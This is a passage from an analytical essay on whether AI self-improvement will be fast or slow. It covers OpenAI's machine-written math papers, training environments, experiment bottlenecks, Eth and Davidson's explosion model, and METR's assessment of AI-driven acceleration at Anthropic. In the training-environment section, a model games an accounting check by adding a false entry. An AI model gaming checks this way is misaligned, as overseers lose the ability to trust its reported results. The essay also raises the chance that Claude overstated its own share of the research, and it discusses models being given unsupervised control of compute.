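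The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. The zeta result did not come from the fixed procedure, and someone edited it for readability.

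OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. But this check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that people still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally checked result.

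OpenAI made the first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that affected the other two, and revising 14 more. These 17 are 2.4% of the collection. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit and that a representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification. The low rate of corrections on the first day is therefore not evidence that the rest are sound.

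Independent mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims in the first days after the release, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. Checking may be slow because some of the papers are very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

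A correct proof also counts as a discovery only if the problem was still unsolved. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the owner of a website listing the problems had missed. This was a useful literature search, but the model had not discovered any new solutions.

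A related dispute concerns OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Its model took 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. If the mathematicians are right, people supplied some of the solution's content.

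The manuscripts are promising evidence that machines can go beyond what people already know. If at least the half that OpenAI had fully verified holds up, a single evaluation has produced well over a hundred groups of new results. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, because its answers follow from axioms that people have already written down and a computer can check many of the proofs. A similar success in medicine would need information that reasoning alone can't supply.

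### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong reviewed Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate to see whose predictions had held up better. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though someone who gave a lot of weight to Cyc might call it a draw.

The reviewer judged that Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about Cyc, because later AI systems did not need to import its knowledge, but that Hanson won the arguments about computing power and standards. Computing power had mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. The field had also largely settled on one type of neural network, and improvements spread easily between applications.

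The reviewer left open how much human content matters. AlphaGo Zero was evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but GPT-4, which seemed a better guide to general intelligence, had learned from a large share of what people have written. The reviewer also argued that programs for the more complicated games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data. DeepMind's StarCraft program did need it, but OpenAI's Dota program learned through self-play, with rewards that people designed and some choices that they scripted.

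One commenter sided with Hanson on this question, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. The commenter sided with Yudkowsky on whether AIs would trade content, since developers usually trained each new model from scratch and reused very little. Others replied that researchers could sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but this generally required that both had started from the same training.

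DeepSeek's more recent method somewhat supports Hanson's expectation that competitors would trade content. The company trains separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to match their outputs, so knowledge passes from one network to another. But this transfer happens within one company, not between competitors.

The commenter's description of AI as mostly imitation was reasonable in 2023. It's less accurate now that models also learn from verifiers, and it will be even harder to defend if many of OpenAI's manuscripts prove correct. Correct manuscripts would not settle the question in Yudkowsky's favour, because the model that wrote them presumably first learned its mathematics from human text.

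## Whether human-made tasks and real-world tests still set the pace

Most of what a current language model knows was not hand-coded, so the speed of hand-coding no longer limits it. A defender of the linear-rate argument could still argue that some other input arrives at a human pace. The most likely candidates are the tasks that experts write for models to practise on, experiments in the physical world, and the computing experiments that show researchers how to train better models. Premise 3 requires the supply of at least one of these to stay roughly constant. If the supply of an input grows with spending, or as AI gets better, the premise fails for that input too.

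### Tasks for models to practise on

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which requires tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. A training environment combines a task with a setting and an automatic score so that a model can learn by trial and error.

Suppose a developer wants a model to reconcile a small firm's accounts. An accountant invents the firm's ledger and bank statements and plants a few typical bookkeeping errors. A programmer sets up a copy of the accounting software that the model can operate and that resets after every attempt. The accountant writes the instructions, and the programmer writes code to check that the planted errors are gone and the ledger matches the bank statements.

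Then they run a model on the task many times. Like tasks a model sets itself, this one mustn't be too easy or too hard. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a batch of 16 has only about a 15% chance of containing a success, so the task is probably still too hard. They also have to read the attempts that passed, because the model may have added a false entry to make the totals match. Each time they find a trick like this, they have to improve the check.

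Many tasks have no single right answer, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points, and another model grades the answers against it. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians helped write 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but developers can also use rubrics like these to train them.

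This work resembles Cyc in that experts write things down one at a time and can't go much faster than they can think. But a Cyc coder had to state the knowledge itself, while the accountant never explains how to find a misplaced payment. The model works that out over thousands of attempts at the same task, so how much it learns is not tied to how much the accountant writes.

The number of experts also depends on the budget. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That is five times what Cyc cost in 38 years, though Anthropic may not have spent it. If each environment cost $1,000, $1 billion would buy a million. The supply of environments could therefore keep rising with the budget, as the supply of hand-coded knowledge could.

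In programming, people no longer have to write each task. *SWE-smith* (Yang et al., 2025) starts with an existing program that has tests, introduces bugs automatically, keeps the ones that make a test fail, and asks a model to fix them. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 open-source projects. People wrote the projects and the tests, so the method still depends on human work, but it gets many more tasks out of that work.

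A good model can also draft tasks and rubrics for a hospital or a law firm. But someone still has to know whether a high score on them means good work, and a model that could judge this reliably would need the training less. The supply of checkable tasks already grows as AI improves. The supply of other tasks grows mostly with spending, and may grow more slowly than spending because the best specialists have other jobs.

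### Whether one-by-one training is a bad sign

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that this spending is evidence of how poorly models learn in general. People don't train separately for every piece of software they might use at work. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, developers would have little reason to train each skill into them beforehand, and if models weren't about to do so, human-level AI was not close.

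One of his examples is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. A developer could train a model to do that. But her job includes many small judgements, some specific to her laboratory, and nobody is going to build a training environment for each.

Patel concludes that AI will arrive late, but his premise could also support a slow takeoff. If every new skill needed its own environment, a model would gain skills only as fast as developers could build environments.

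The usual reply is that developers only need enough environments to automate AI research, not every job. The automated researchers can then look for a learning method as efficient as a person's, which would let the model learn the biologist's job by doing it. Patel found this very implausible, because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that human researchers have worked on for decades.

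His objection is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can create abilities they don't have themselves. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not have beaten it at chess. But this reply works only if models can learn to do AI research from environments. It is easy to score code on its speed, but much harder to score a decision to spend six months on one idea and drop another.

### Physical experiments

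Some experiments take a fixed time because they study a process that takes a fixed time. Doctors have to wait two years to learn whether a drug prevents relapses for two years. Mouse pregnancies last about three weeks, regardless of the scientist's ability.

More money can shorten some trials a great deal by paying for more patients. Suppose 2% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug halves that. With 10,000 people in each group, there would be about 200 heart attacks among the untreated and 100 among the treated after one year, enough for a clear result. With 1,000 people in each group, it would take about ten years to count as many. Adding patients saves time only because heart attacks happen throughout the trial. If the drug did nothing until the fifth year of treatment, observing a million patients for a month would not reveal the benefit.

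Experiments that depend on earlier results are also easier to speed up than they seem. Suppose a design involves ten choices with two options each, the best option at each step depends on the earlier choices, and every experiment takes a month. Testing both options one step at a time takes 20 experiments and ten months. Testing all four combinations of two steps at once also takes 20 experiments, but only five months. Testing every combination in a single month takes 1,024 experiments, and with twenty choices it would take over a million. Running steps in parallel therefore saves time with few extra experiments at first, but combining many steps takes too many experiments to be practical. A machine that could predict most of the results might need to run only a few of the experiments, so this is another way that ability can substitute for time.

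A recent discovery in biology shows how hard it is to tell who or what saved time. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, four years of human research went into the result before the model contributed anything. Even if Claude then did a year's analysis in a day, the whole project would have taken about four years instead of five.

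But some of the four years presumably went into choosing what to test, interpreting results and raising money rather than waiting for experiments, and a capable model might have shortened that work if the group had used it from the start. Without a breakdown of the time, the case supports the claim that machines still depend on people's experimental results better than it supports any particular estimate of how much waiting for those results slows progress.

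Anthropic's study of how scientists use Claude gives a rough idea of where their time goes. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the study covered 207,000 research sessions in August and September 2026. Collecting data takes 28.6% of researchers' working time but made up only 11.5% of the sessions. Data analysis takes 27.6% of their time and made up 33.7%. If AI cut the time spent on everything except data collection to zero, researchers could do about three and a half times as much work. Science could speed up by more than that, because data collection can get faster too, and an experiment can run while the scientist does something else.

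The same study found that researchers in AI and machine learning, who are 1.2% of the world's researchers, accounted for 15.2% of research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Their experiments run mostly on computers. In medicine or materials science, physical experiments are the most likely limit on the pace of progress, because more money buys more of them but often doesn't make each one faster. They would slow AI self-improvement only to the extent that better AI depends on them, for instance through new ways of making chips.

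### Computing experiments

Physical limits on hardware still apply when the research is about software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research but computing power stopped growing. This assumption is harsher than premise 3, which allows a steady supply of new content. In their scenario, all further progress has to come from software, by which they mean everything except the hardware, including training methods and data selection.

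They expect the workforce to be enormous because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy. The hardware that trained a model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect that number to reach millions by the time AI can do the whole job, though the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought.

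To show when progress would speed up, they use a toy model in which each AI writes one research paper a month. One AI needs two papers to find a way of doubling efficiency, and the same hardware then runs two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down. The first doubling takes two months, the second takes two AIs three months to write six papers, and the third takes four AIs four and a half months to write 18. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second one and a half, and each later one three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, much as in Solomonoff's example.

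Outside the toy model, they summarise this contest with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | First five doubling times, in days | What follows |
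|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about a thirtyfold gain in 300 days, then slower progress |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about a thousandfold gain in 300 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | no finite limit on the gain within about 82 days, until r falls |

Even the first row describes a year of fast progress. Eth and Davidson think that progress might roughly match the current yearly gains from software, hardware and spending combined, but it would start from AI that could already automate AI research.

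### How good the estimates of r are

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers, and got a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also allow for gains missing from these figures, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4.

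All of those figures come from years when computing power was growing fast, and that growth may explain part of them. Researchers could run more experiments every year, and each new scale may have offered easy improvements that couldn't be tested before. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed. Because the threshold for acceleration is 1, they think a software explosion is reasonably likely but say that nobody can be confident either way.

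They have several reasons for not reducing r further. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same hardware can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can often replace large ones. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need little computing power to test.

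The first of these answers is weaker for experiments that use a whole data centre to train one model. If a method gets twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments with models as capable as before, but they can still run only one experiment of this size at a time. How much this matters depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones, and the GPT-4 example covers only certain properties of one model.

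Training time is a further obstacle, because a leading model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. Training runs would only have to become fairly short for a fast takeoff, which doesn't require Ord's singular growth.

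The supply of computing experiments grows as companies spend more on chips. It also grows as AI improves, even in the scenario where the hardware is constant, because better software and experimental design get more out of each chip.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a sceptical case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI is transforming research and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will increase as developers use more agents, and that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

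One of his reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already run experiments that lower a model's test loss, its average prediction error on new text, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. He argues that the best researchers get many ideas to work together at large scale, and that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched for good model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

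AutoML is a fair reason for caution, but its programs searched among options that people had laid out, whereas agents can read papers, write code and diagnose a failed run. Lambert accepts that these agents will do more. His point about combining many ideas is stronger, because nobody has a good way to score that work, and so nobody has a good environment for training agents to do it.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher may get a lot from three or four at a time, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions, so going from 9,000 copies to 10,000 adds little. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing which implies that the part of a job you can't speed up eventually determines how long the whole job takes. He thinks that part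 is the intuition of a few people and the time experiments need.

Anthropic ran into something like this. By June 2026, Claude was producing code faster than people could review it, so human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind those figures, contrasts this with the company's first two years, when people wrote the code themselves. But review remains the bottleneck only as long as people insist on doing it or models do it badly, so the slow part of the job can change even though Lambert's law is permanent.

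His remaining reason is that people will keep deciding who gets the computers, since no company will let its models control billions of dollars' worth of them unsupervised. He calls this a minor friction. A company afraid of losing to its rivals could also decide to give its models that control.

These frictions would make each additional agent contribute less than the last, but progress could still speed up every year if the number and quality of agents rose fast enough. Lambert's forecast that progress will be closer to linear therefore depends on how strong the frictions are, which he doesn't try to measure.

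### How much of the research machines do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works entirely alone. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "leads" a task at level 4 if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, or higher, and no area had reached level 5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

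Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, and Claude did much of the assessment. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude overestimated its own part in the work, the index would be too high, and nobody outside the company has repeated the assessment.

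The share of the work that Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster research went. If that 26% took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

In September, Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup were fairly modest. It reported no sustained twofold acceleration, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an estimate of at least 1.5 times from Anthropic's report on the model Opus 5.5. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues called the feedback loops in AI research "not currently strong enough" to be self-sustaining.

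### METR's November assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, published a more detailed estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate followed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers examined training compute, staffing, and results from released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

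Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

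METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. People were still in charge, and AI helped mostly as an assistant. But if human labour or computing power had fixed the speed of research, better assistants could not have changed it this much.

METR also saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months. But it says it has no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. If METR were sure of the conclusion, it would be strong evidence against every candidate in this section.

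The measurements also have gaps that matter here.

- The index is based on tasks that are easy to check, for which developers can most easily build training environments. Progress on work like Lambert's combining of ideas may be slower.
- Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison.
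- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

METR's researchers were free to publish their overall conclusions, and they disclosed that the redactions happened. Readers still have to take much on trust, particularly about the bottlenecks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

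Staff gave much larger estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers.

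### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

The twelvefold and twofold figures may not conflict. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than it speeds up progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra's calculation assumes that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If growth in compute and growth in efficiency used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then efficiency has to grow three times as fast for the combined growth rate to double. Given the uncertainty, she allows for two to three times.

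Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and computing experiments. She assumes they matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. Without extra compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she estimates that after several months at the higher speed it takes roughly ten times the labour, though she calls this very uncertain.

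If she is right, limits on experiments already prevent most of a tenfold gain in labour at Anthropic from reaching the finished model, and a defender of slow takeoff could fairly cite this. But the formula puts no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress, because it assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is exactly 1. An elasticity below 1 would create a ceiling. Under the formula, ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a hundred times the labour would make efficiency grow ten times as fast and overall capability about five and a half times as fast.

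The doubling also doesn't refute Cunningham and colleagues. They asked whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs stayed fixed, but Anthropic's computing power kept growing at its previous rate. AI could have raised the company's rate of progress to a new, steady level without starting a loop that keeps raising it.

A single step of this sort has some precedent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit for those three was a straight line followed by a steeper one, and the change seemed to come from the arrival of models trained to reason. One of the measures was logarithmic, like Elo ratings in chess.

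Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra reads as a doubling plausibly due to AI. She thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and twelve months of scores are not yet enough to tell compounding from a single step up to a faster, steady rate.
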